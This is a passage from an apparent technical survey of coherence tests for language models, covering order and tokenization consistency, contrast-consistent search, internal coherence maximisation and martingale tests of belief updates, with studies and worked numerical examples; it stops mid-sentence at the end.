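Incoherence of this kind is widespread. In *CONTESTS*, Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend hid two adjacent words and computed their joint probability in both orders. They tested seven masked models and eleven others that they prompted to fill the gaps. All 18 showed a statistically significant difference on Wikipedia text, and 16 did on news articles. But the test only checks whether the differences centre on zero, so it can miss large differences that cancel out. With tens of thousands of word pairs, it can also detect very small ones. The masked models' median differences were close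 to zero, with a wide spread.

Wagner and colleagues also found that entropy can help indicate which order is better, which the size of a residual cannot do. The actual words tended to get a higher probability in the order that had lower entropy at the first step, when both words were hidden, and higher entropy at the second.

### Diffusion language models

The same issue arises in diffusion language models, which can write whole answers. They start with every token hidden and reveal them over several steps, in an order set by a rule. *DUEL* (2026) expresses the probability of a text under such a model as a sum over all the orders in which the rule might reveal it. The program that writes the answers is therefore coherent as a whole, even if the network gives a text a different probability in each order.

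The training objective penalises disagreement between orders. Suppose a two-token text has probability 0.3 in one order and 0.1 in the other, and the program picks an order at random. The text's overall probability is 0.2, and the negative logarithm of that is 1.61. The training objective instead averages the negative logarithms for the two orders, which gives 1.75. The extra 0.14 would disappear only if both orders gave the text the same probability.

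*Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) points out that a network could in principle reach the same minimum loss in every token order. In its experiments, however, a model that learned all orders at once improved more slowly at first than a left-to-right model of the same size. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025) found that models predict text less well the further their training order departs from left to right. Both results are consistent with the poor performance of the permuted GPT-2 models.

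As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used the gap between two prediction orders in one network to flag wrong answers. Existing detectors for diffusion models use other signals. *DynHD* (2026) and *DeMTS* (2026) train classifiers on how each token's entropy changes from step to step. In an example from *DynHD*, the entropy falls smoothly towards zero for a factual answer but rebounds near the end for a hallucinated one. *TRE* cautions that such trained detectors may not transfer well to other datasets.

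Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration*, come closer to testing an identity. They feed a finished answer back into the network with no tokens hidden, average the log-probabilities it gives the tokens already there, and treat the result as a measure of confidence. A token has probability 1 given a text that contains it, so any lower probability is strictly a violation. But the network is never trained to predict visible tokens, so there is little reason to read its outputs at those positions as probabilities given the visible token.

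On four sets of mathematical problems, their score had an average AUROC of 63.7% for LLaDA-Instruct-8B, a diffusion model. The usual estimate of the answer's likelihood, made by hiding random tokens and measuring how well the model recovers them, reached 57.3% and needed 32 times as many runs. For a later version of the model, the figures were 59.2% and 56.7%.

Other methods generate text repeatedly. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) compares answers that LLaDA wrote with different random seeds. Disagreement between them detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 61% on TriviaQA and HotpotQA and 66% on PopQA, another set of factual questions. *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeatedly hides and reconstructs parts of a text, and locates errors by how often each token changes. Like semantic entropy, both methods detect uncertainty, but they don't prove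 incoherence, because a coherent model that gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each will also alternate between them.

### One string, many tokenizations

Even with the order fixed, a string of characters can correspond to many token sequences. The word "probable" may be a single token, or "prob" followed by "able". A tokenizer always returns the same standard split for a given text, but the model also assigns some probability to the others. Suppose it assigns probability 0.01 to the single token, 0.02 to "prob", and 0.005 to "able" after "prob". The second split then has probability 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001. The two splits are mutually exclusive, so they need not be equally likely. If there are no other splits, the word has probability 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0101.

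Cao and Rimell argued in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) that evaluations should use this sum instead of the standard split alone. The number of splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, so they estimated the sum by importance sampling, which draws splits at random, divides each split's probability by the chance of drawing it, and averages the results. If a program draws the single token 90% of the time and the pair 10% of the time, the results are 0.01 / 0.9 = 0.0111 and 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. Their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is the correct 0.0101.

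In practice the correction is usually small. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues found in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023) that it changed the log-likelihood by at most 0.5% in most cases, though by more for text with long, complex words. Geh and colleagues proved in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) that computing the sum exactly is #P-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method. In the cases they examined, the standard split accounted for practically the whole sum. Scores based on non-standard splits can still outperform ordinary ones on question answering, according to *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025).

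*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that if only the standard split of each string is counted, the probabilities of all strings, which should sum to 1, can sum to less. The fault is in the scoring, since the model's probabilities for token sequences still sum to 1. One remedy the paper considers is to divide every string's score by the total. This restores normalisation but cannot help tell right answers from wrong ones, because every score is divided by the same number.

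### Answers that change with the split

A change in the answer when the same question is tokenized differently would be a more promising signal of error. Probability theory allows such a change, because a coherent distribution over token sequences can assign different probabilities to an answer depending on how the question is tokenized. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Broken Tokens?* that models respond to unusual tokenizations as if the text contained misspellings. But the correct answer depends only on the characters, so if two tokenizations lead to incompatible answers, at least one answer is wrong.

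When two tokenizations of the same text give different answers, which one is wrong depends on the task. Zheng and colleagues tested three models on 20 benchmarks with the text split into tokens at random. On average, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its performance with standard tokenization, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. But a non-standard split improved arithmetic with ten-digit numbers. Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. Grouping them from the right, as 1, 000 and 000, raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%.

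These figures set a minimum for how often disagreement would be a false alarm. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, OLMo's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 48.4% under random splits, so the new split must have turned a right answer into a wrong one on at least 37% of the questions. Only 14.6% of the original answers were wrong, so even if disagreement flagged all of them, at least 72% of the flags would fall on correct answers. For Qwen, whose accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 92.2%, the same calculation gives a minimum of 28%. The method could work better for stronger models, but the accuracies alone are not enough to tell.

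*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) examines how splitting the same prompt into different tokens affects the output of OLMo-2 7B. The researchers always chose the most likely next token, so only the split of the prompt could change the output. The model solved some programming tasks only with a non-standard split, but on average such splits led to more failures than ordinary sampling. During training, the model's success with non-standard splits rose together with its success with standard ones. The researchers used the splits to find additional solutions and did not test whether disagreement between answers from different splits reveals an error.

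Any such detector would also need separate thresholds for different languages, models and tasks. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that sensitivity to how text is split into tokens varies widely between them, so a rate of disagreement that is unusual for one language could be normal for another.

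## Negation consistency in hidden activations

The tests so far use the probabilities or logits that a model computes for tokens. A model's hidden activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, may contain information about truth that the output does not show. For example, a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions even if its activations differ between true and false statements. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed using an identity to find this information. If a model represents truth internally, the representation should give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to 1, and they expected few other features of the activations to do the same. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a feature with this property without using labelled answers.

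### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both texts, and CCS records the activations at the last token of each.

The two texts differ in their last word as well as in whether they are true. A classifier that gave 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" would satisfy the identity, but its output would not depend on which text is true. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average activations of the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This removes most of the difference caused by the last word.

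A linear probe then converts the activations for each text into a number between 0 and 1. It computes a weighted sum z of the activations plus a constant, and applies the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Let y be the result for the "Yes" text and n the result for the "No" text. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only the probe's weights and constant, to minimise the average over all pairs of

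loss = (y + n − 1)² + min(y, n)²

The consistency term, (y + n − 1)², is the square of the residual. On its own, it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything. The confidence term, min(y, n)², discourages this because it is small only when y or n is small.

| y | n | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
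| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.85 |

Both y and 1 − n estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes", so CCS averages them. The average is 0.9 for the first pair in the table, 0.5 for the second and 0.6 for the third.

Swapping y and n in every pair leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine whether a high average means "Yes" or "No". Burns and colleagues report whichever reading gives the higher accuracy on the test set. Their evaluation therefore uses labels, though only to choose between the two readings, and they describe a way to make that choice, in principle, without labels.

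They tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. These averages leave out one model, T0, whose training data had included nine of the ten datasets:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| Asking directly, adjusted so that each answer is equally common | 67.2 | 6.1 |
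| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Classifier trained on labelled activations | 83.7 | 2.4 |

CCS was 4 points better than the adjusted answers on average, but the difference varied widely between models. CCS was almost 13 points better on T5 and 2 points worse on RoBERTa.

In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the model. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is evidence that activations can be used to distinguish right from wrong answers when the output does not. However, the evidence comes from one model, since the prefix had little effect on most of the others.

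### Other features satisfy the same identity

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss cannot single out truth, because a detector for any property that a question either has or lacks can reach the lowest possible loss, zero. For example, if y = 1 and n = 0 for questions that mention an animal, and y = 0 and n = 1 for all others, the two numbers always sum to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero. A perfect truth detector would have the same loss.

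A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any question, one can replace y and n with 1 − y and 1 − n. The pair 0.9 and 0.2, for example, becomes 0.1 and 0.8. The answer flips from "Yes" to "No", and the residual changes from 0.1 to −0.1, which leaves its square the same. By choosing which questions to flip, one can turn any probe into any other classifier without changing the loss. (The proof uses a corrected confidence term, because the original favours low numbers. Two values of 0.1 have a loss of 0.65 and two values of 0.9 have a loss of 1.45, although both pairs miss a sum of 1 by 0.8.)

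The theorems show that such classifiers exist, but not that CCS will find them. A linear probe can only use weighted sums of activations, so it may be unable to detect many arbitrary properties. As Farquhar and colleagues note, which feature the probe learns depends on the prompt, the model and the training algorithm. CCS could still work if truth were usually the most prominent feature left after normalisation, but that is an empirical claim about models and datasets, and the identity is not evidence for it.

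"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" shows that probes trained for negation consistency with Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) can detect a feature unrelated to truth. In one experiment, the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, then trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. CCS did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of its probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

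In a more realistic version, each prompt included a character called Alice's opinion of the review, randomly chosen to be positive or negative. CCS learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This feature satisfies the identity because exactly one text in each pair agrees with Alice. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may track only whether the same word appears twice, rather than Alice's beliefs.

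The failure can also be partial. In a topic classification task, the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, while accuracy on other topics stayed fairly high, so a researcher who checked only those topics would have missed the problem.

The rule that probabilities sum to 1 may also contribute little when CCS succeeds. Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't use the rule; it finds the direction along which the differences within contrast pairs vary most. Farquhar and colleagues found that PCA and CCS agree more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. They also cite Scott Emmons, who calculated from the original results that PCA is about 97–98% as effective as CCS. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from the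 contrast pairs.

Collin Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Adding more mathematical identities would not necessarily isolate the model's own knowledge, because a person with false beliefs can be perfectly coherent.

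### Whether a large violation still marks a bad answer

Features other than truth can satisfy the identity, but a violation might still reveal an unreliable answer. If y = 0.9 and n = 0.7, the two estimates of the probability of "Yes" are y = 0.9 and 1 − n = 0.3, which cannot both be accurate.

However, a large residual also implies low confidence. CCS's answer depends on the difference between y and n, and the residual depends on their sum. Because both numbers lie between 0 and 1,

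|y + n − 1| + |y − n| ≤ 1

A residual of 0.6 therefore means the averaged answer lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Answers near 0.5 are probably wrong more often, so residuals could predict errors without adding any information beyond confidence. A fair test would compare pairs with the same averaged answer, such as (0.9, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.4), which both give 0.6. If residuals carry extra information, the answers from inconsistent pairs should be wrong more often. No published study appears to have made this comparison for CCS.

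A violation may also come from the probe rather than the model, because the probe may fit a new question badly. The method of measurement matters even for a model's outputs. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to less than 1 on average when read from the first token, but to more than 1 when the model wrote them out.

The way a model represents the word "not" can also cause failures. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) report that Levinstein and Herrmann found CCS probes do not generalise to negated versions of their data. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that this depends on the model. They trained supervised probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on all six topics for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct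 but on none for Llama-2-7B. In a weaker model, a conflict between a statement and its negation may therefore not indicate a mistake about the fact.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, measured contradictions directly in 16 models. They trained CCS probes on pairs of harmful and safe statements, and defined a contradiction index that is meant to give the probability that a model agrees with both statements or rejects both. If a probe gives the statements probabilities a and b, and the "No" texts the complementary values, the index is

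ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a statement and its negation get probabilities of 0.85 and 0.88, the index is 0.77, a clear contradiction. But the index is also high when a coherent model is undecided. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5, and probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29 give 0.41. The median index was also 0.41 in the layers of larger models where the probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy. Some of the pairs are also not strict negations, so both statements could be false. Sadiekh and colleagues found less contradiction and higher accuracy in instruction-tuned models, but they compared models and layers rather than right and wrong answers within one model.

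*UHP Detection* (2026) tests models that process both images and text. It reports that a detector using both affirmative and contradictory statements finds hallucinations better than one using either kind alone. The combined detector also uses more statements, which could explain some of the gain.

CCS has done poorly as a practical detector. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) tested it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three collections of true and false statements and found that it mostly did worse than asking the model directly.

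### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replaced the search for a direction in the activations with a search for a coherent set of labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), uses the model's output probabilities. It gives a set of labels the score

U = α × Σ log P(label | its question and all the other labelled examples) − number of inconsistencies

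The sum measures *mutual predictability*, or how well the model can infer each label from the others. Giving every example the same label would make the labels easy to predict, so the score subtracts a penalty for logical contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to one mathematics problem as correct.

The search begins with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this causes. The search keeps the new labels if the score rises, and keeps them with probability e^(−d/T) if the score falls by d, where T decreases over time. It would keep labels that lower the score by 5 61% of the time at T = 10, but less than 1% at T = 1.

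The contradiction penalty has little weight. With the usual starting value of α = 50, raising the probability of one label from 0.90 to 0.94 adds 2.2 to the score. Removing one contradictory pair adds only 2, even though each pair counts twice in the formula. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so they added the repair step.

They then fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels, with these accuracies in per cent:

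| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer to a question that invites misconceptions true? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The supplied labels for Alpaca came from one crowd worker per example, so they contain more errors than the others. The CCS figures use the best layer and the better of the two readings.

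Wen and colleagues attribute most of ICM's success to mutual predictability. Removing the consistency rule made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but the rule was crucial on Alpaca, because without it ICM almost always gave every example the same label. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) likewise defines coherence as a joint likelihood under the pretrained model. In that sense, labels that obey the rules of probability are coherent only if the model also assigns them a high joint probability.

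ICM's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, the errors in ICM's labels may also be consistent with one another, and a check for contradictions would tend to miss them.

Later work illustrates that coherent labels need not describe facts, and that ICM can find different coherent sets of labels for people who disagree. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral judgements in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used it to reproduce the opinions of different personas, including people from different countries. On a set of survey questions, using ICM's labels led to 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% using the real answers.

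ICM also cannot find a concept that the model has no reason to consider. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

### Simpler methods and harder tests

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, could not reproduce ICM's results with the official code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. A user without ground-truth labels would not know when to stop.

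They also found that much simpler methods come close to training on correct labels. On Alpaca, a prompt containing one example with a random label was within 1 point of prompts with several correct labels. On GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on the model's direct answers after removing contradictions worked almost as well as training on correct labels. When two solutions gave different results, they marked only the one the model was more confident in as correct. This consistency rule does improve the labels, but it needs several candidate answers to the same question.

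The consistency rule can leak the answers on TruthfulQA because, as Shrivastava and colleagues explain, it requires two responses to be given the same label if their true labels are the same. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host a national government. If all the listed responses are false, the rule requires them all to get the same label, so recognising one obvious error is enough to label them all false.

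In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests for CCS, PCA and several other methods, using two Llama 3.1 models. When they added a character's agreement to one of two mathematics solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

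Political statements caused a similar problem without any inserted text. When the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct, almost every method's predictions matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Canavan and colleagues describe *Cluster-norm*, an earlier attempt to reduce such distractions, as grouping similar contrast pairs and normalising each group separately. They tried it on some of their tests, but it did not change their conclusions.

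Unbalanced data had mixed effects. CCS did as well or better on mathematics when all its training solutions were wrong, but clearly worse when all were right. To test the detection of malicious computer commands, Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on data in which at least 99% of the commands were safe. Only a probe trained on labelled examples of a much easier task exceeded an AUROC of 75%, reaching 87% on the larger model but 67% on the smaller one.

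The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give very high or very low scores to the solutions and middling scores to the value judgements. But for every unsupervised method, the solutions accounted for less than 60% of the variation in scores, where 50% would mean that the two kinds of statement varied equally. The CCS loss encourages this overconfidence. Giving a value judgement and its negation 0.5 each is coherent, but the confidence term then adds 0.25 to the loss, whereas arbitrarily giving one of them 1 and the other 0 makes the loss zero.

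## Belief updates that should average out: the martingale test

The negation rule compares two probabilities held at the same time. Probability theory also has a rule for how beliefs change over time, called the martingale property, which requires the expected value of tomorrow's belief to equal today's belief.

### From total probability to the martingale property

Suppose a forecaster is about to make an observation x that bears on an event A. By the law of total probability,

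P(A) = Σ P(x) P(A | x)

where the sum runs over everything the forecaster might observe. After observing x, a coherent forecaster's belief in A becomes P(A | x). The right-hand side is therefore the average of tomorrow's possible beliefs, weighted by the probabilities the forecaster gives them today.

For example, a forecaster believes A with probability 0.6 and expects a report that is equally likely to move this belief to 0.8 or to 0.5. The expected belief is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, so the residual is 0.05. The forecaster could remove the residual by raising today's belief to 0.65, or by lowering the probability assigned to the favourable report to one third, since 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.6.

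A language model cannot fail this test when the belief is the chance that its finished answer will be correct, averaged over all the ways it might continue the text. *BRIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, points out that this chance is always a martingale as the text grows. This is true of bad models as well as good ones, for the same reason that a left-to-right model always satisfies the chain rule. A useful test needs a second way to obtain the same probability.

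### Data whose order carries no information

One such route is to use exchangeable data, whose order carries no information. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to invent the rest.

The order of the patients does not matter, so the probability that patient 51 recovers and patient 52 does not must equal the probability of the reverse. Adding to each the probability that both recover shows that the two patients have the same chance of recovery. Inventing a result for patient 51 first should therefore leave the prediction for patient 52 unchanged on average.

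Suppose 30 of the first 50 patients recovered. A standard Bayesian forecaster puts the next patient's chance of recovery at (30 + 1) / (50 + 2) = 0.596. After an invented recovery the chance rises to 32/53 = 0.604, and after an invented failure it falls to 31/53 = 0.585. The weighted average is 0.596 × 0.604 + 0.404 × 0.585 = 0.596, as required.

The martingale property need not hold for ordinary text. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" is far more probable in the next position than in the one after it, so even a perfect model of text would fail this test. When a model fails on exchangeable data, its token probabilities may still be coherent, but they do not fit such data.

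### Coin flips, numbers and invented patients

Falck and colleagues gave models a list of random samples, had them generate more, and checked two consequences of the martingale property. The average of the generated values should stay the same along the sequence, and the change from one value to a later one should be unrelated to the value before both. A model failed a check if its result lay outside the 95% interval for a Bayesian forecaster that generated samples in the same way.

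They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4:

| Data | Samples given | Samples generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Most models passed; GPT-4 failed for two of three coins |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent failures |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | All but GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Written records of symptoms and diseases | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed |

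Falck and colleagues conclude that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way. They call the effect "introspective hallucination", because a model changes its predictions after reading data it made up itself. A model can do this without giving a wrong answer, and the experiments did not test whether larger violations accompany worse predictions. Long sequences also make the test severe, because a model with a 1% chance of losing track at each sample has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 samples.

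Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept these violations but argue that they should be judged by how much they reduce accuracy. Suppose the ideal forecast is 0.6, and a model gives 0.7 with the examples in one order and 0.5 with them in another. On average, each forecast's log loss is about 0.03 bits higher than the ideal forecast's. (Predicting a fair coin flip has a log loss of 1 bit.) Averaging the two forecasts gives 0.6 and removes the excess loss.

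With 256 examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.020 bits per prediction on data with two possible values and 0.039 bits on data with four. The 14-billion-parameter version lost 0.011 and 0.022 bits. These losses are small. Chlon and colleagues also prove that the average squared distance between a model's forecasts for two random orders of the examples is at most twice its average loss, measured in natural logarithms. As with the triangle inequality, the difference between forecasts sets a minimum for the average error.

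### Answering the same question repeatedly

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to multiple-choice questions. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to answer one question many times in a single text, so each model read its earlier answers before giving the next one. A model's own answers add no evidence about the question, so the probability of each option should stay the same on average. In an example from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

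Kim and colleagues reduced the drift by putting a few separately sampled answers, called seed answers, into the prompt. But less drift did not always mean better probabilities. The table shows Llama's results on CommonsenseQA, where calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy:

| Seed answers | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 0.127 |
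| 1 | 74.0 | 0.152 |
| 5 | 78.0 | 0.197 |

Accuracy rose to 78.0%, the same as when the model was asked directly, but calibration got worse. On TinyMMLU, a short version of the MMLU exam, calibration improved with more seed answers. Fine-tuning the model to match its early probabilities to its later ones also reduced the drift. Kim and colleagues warn that this stabilises beliefs whether or not they are correct.

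### The Martingale Score

Reasoning can also change a belief without any new data. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, look for a pattern in such changes. For many questions, they record a belief b and the change Δb that follows, and fit the line

Δb = β₀ + M × b + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If the martingale property holds, the expected change is zero at every value of b, so M should be zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. For example, if beliefs of 0.8 rise by 0.03 on average and beliefs of 0.2 fall by 0.03, M is 0.06 / 0.6 = 0.1. The score can be zero even when the property fails. If every belief rose by 0.05, M would be zero, but the expected change would be 0.05 at every value of b.

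He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The questions covered forecasts of real events, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They received no special instructions, a prompt to think critically, or a prompt to argue only for their existing belief.

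With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. They averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. A score of 0.037 means that a belief of 0.9 rises by about 0.03 more per reasoning step than a belief of 0.1. All three negative scores came from paper decisions when the model was prompted to argue only for its existing belief, which one would expect to cause the most entrenchment. In debates about forecasts, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

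The measured beliefs came from a judge, usually GPT-4o, that read the reasoning and assigned a probability to each step. It was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, and it saw all the steps at once. The scores may therefore partly reflect how the text persuades a reader, or how later steps influence the judge's rating of earlier ones. Other language-model judges agreed fairly well with GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.78, but their shared instructions could bias them all in the same way.

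### Whether the score tracks accuracy

In forecasting, settings with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, settings with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than a forecaster who always says 50%, while those near 0.04 did worse. He et al. say this relation holds across all their settings, but they list as a limitation that they did not demonstrate it for paper decisions.

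Each data point in this evidence is one model with one prompt and one reasoning method, tested on more than 100 questions in one domain. The slope is fitted across those questions, so it cannot show which answers are wrong. The correlation also does not establish He and colleagues' conclusion that entrenchment causes errors, even though they controlled for factors such as the model and the prompt.

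A test for single answers would need a residual for each question. To get one, a researcher could have the model reason about the same question many times and compare its average final belief with its initial one. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether models are wrong more often on questions where this gap is larger.

### Predictable changes that are not mistakes

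The martingale property constrains the average update, although He and colleagues describe it informally as a rule that the direction of an update should be unpredictable. Suppose a forecaster gives a volcano a 10% chance of erupting this month. There is a 90% chance of a quiet week, after which the forecaster's belief will fall to 5%, and a 10% chance of tremors, after which it will rise to 55%. The belief will probably fall, but its expected value is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, so the forecaster does not violate the property.

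An observer may also be able to predict a belief update because they know something the forecaster does not. Someone who knows that 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13 can predict that careful reasoning will lower a model's belief that 1,001 is prime. This does not violate the martingale property, which restricts only what can be predicted from the information the forecaster already has.

The harder case is a pattern across many questions. Suppose a model's initial probabilities are too close to 0.5. Statements it gives a probability of 0.7 are true 90% of the time, and those it gives 0.3 are true 10% of the time. If reasoning moves these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the expected squared error falls from 0.13 to 0.09, yet the Martingale Score is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, which looks like extreme entrenchment. This is still a real violation, because the model could have learned to correct its initial probabilities,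 but the mistake lies in those probabilities rather than in the reasoning.

*Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) shows that if forecasts of an event are calibrated, meaning that each one matches the event's frequency given all the forecasts so far, the sequence must be a martingale. Forecasters can therefore use the revisions to test for miscalibration before the outcome is known. The test doesn't show whether the earlier or the later forecasts are at fault.

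He et al. found that reasoning had a small tendency to move beliefs towards the truth, which suggests that some of the predictable movement was beneficial. But accuracy was worse in forecasting settings with high scores, so the movement probably didn't always help.

### Measurement noise and overreaction

Errors in measuring beliefs can push the Martingale Score in the opposite direction. If a judge happens to rate a belief too high, its next rating will probably be lower, which looks like a retreat from the original belief. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that a perfectly rational agent would then get an average score of

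−σ² / (V + σ²)

where V is the variance of the true beliefs and σ² is the variance of the measurement errors. If the beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the errors one of 0.1, the score is −0.01 / 0.10 = −0.1. This assumes that the errors at different steps are independent. If that were true of the judge in the *Martingale Score* experiments, the real entrenchment would be stronger than the reported figures.

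Akke and colleagues correct the bias by using the belief from one step earlier to estimate the slope, because its measurement error does not affect the change that follows. This changed a simulated Bayesian agent's score from −0.035 to 0.002, which was not significantly different from zero.

They also used a second consequence of the martingale property, which *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes as a test of human beliefs. If the uncertainty of a belief p is measured as p(1 − p), the belief's squared movement must on average equal the reduction in its uncertainty. In the coherent version of the first example, a belief of 0.6 moves to 0.8 with probability one third and otherwise to 0.5. The expected squared movement is 1/3 × 0.04 + 2/3 × 0.01 = 0.02, which matches the fall in expected uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.22. Average squared movement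 greater than the reduction in uncertainty suggests overreaction, and less suggests entrenchment.

Akke and colleagues applied both tests to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the models chose chemistry and biology experiments and received the results. All five overreacted to the new data. This is compatible with the entrenchment found by He and colleagues, who studied reasoning without incoming data. Akke and colleagues caution that satisfying the martingale property is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing experiments well.

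### Bayes' rule from a model's own probabilities

The martingale property restricts only the average update. Bayes' rule allows a more detailed test because it determines the update for each piece of evidence. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, calculate every term in the rule from a model's token probabilities. In one example, the competing hypotheses are that a speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers."

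For hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, Bayes' rule requires

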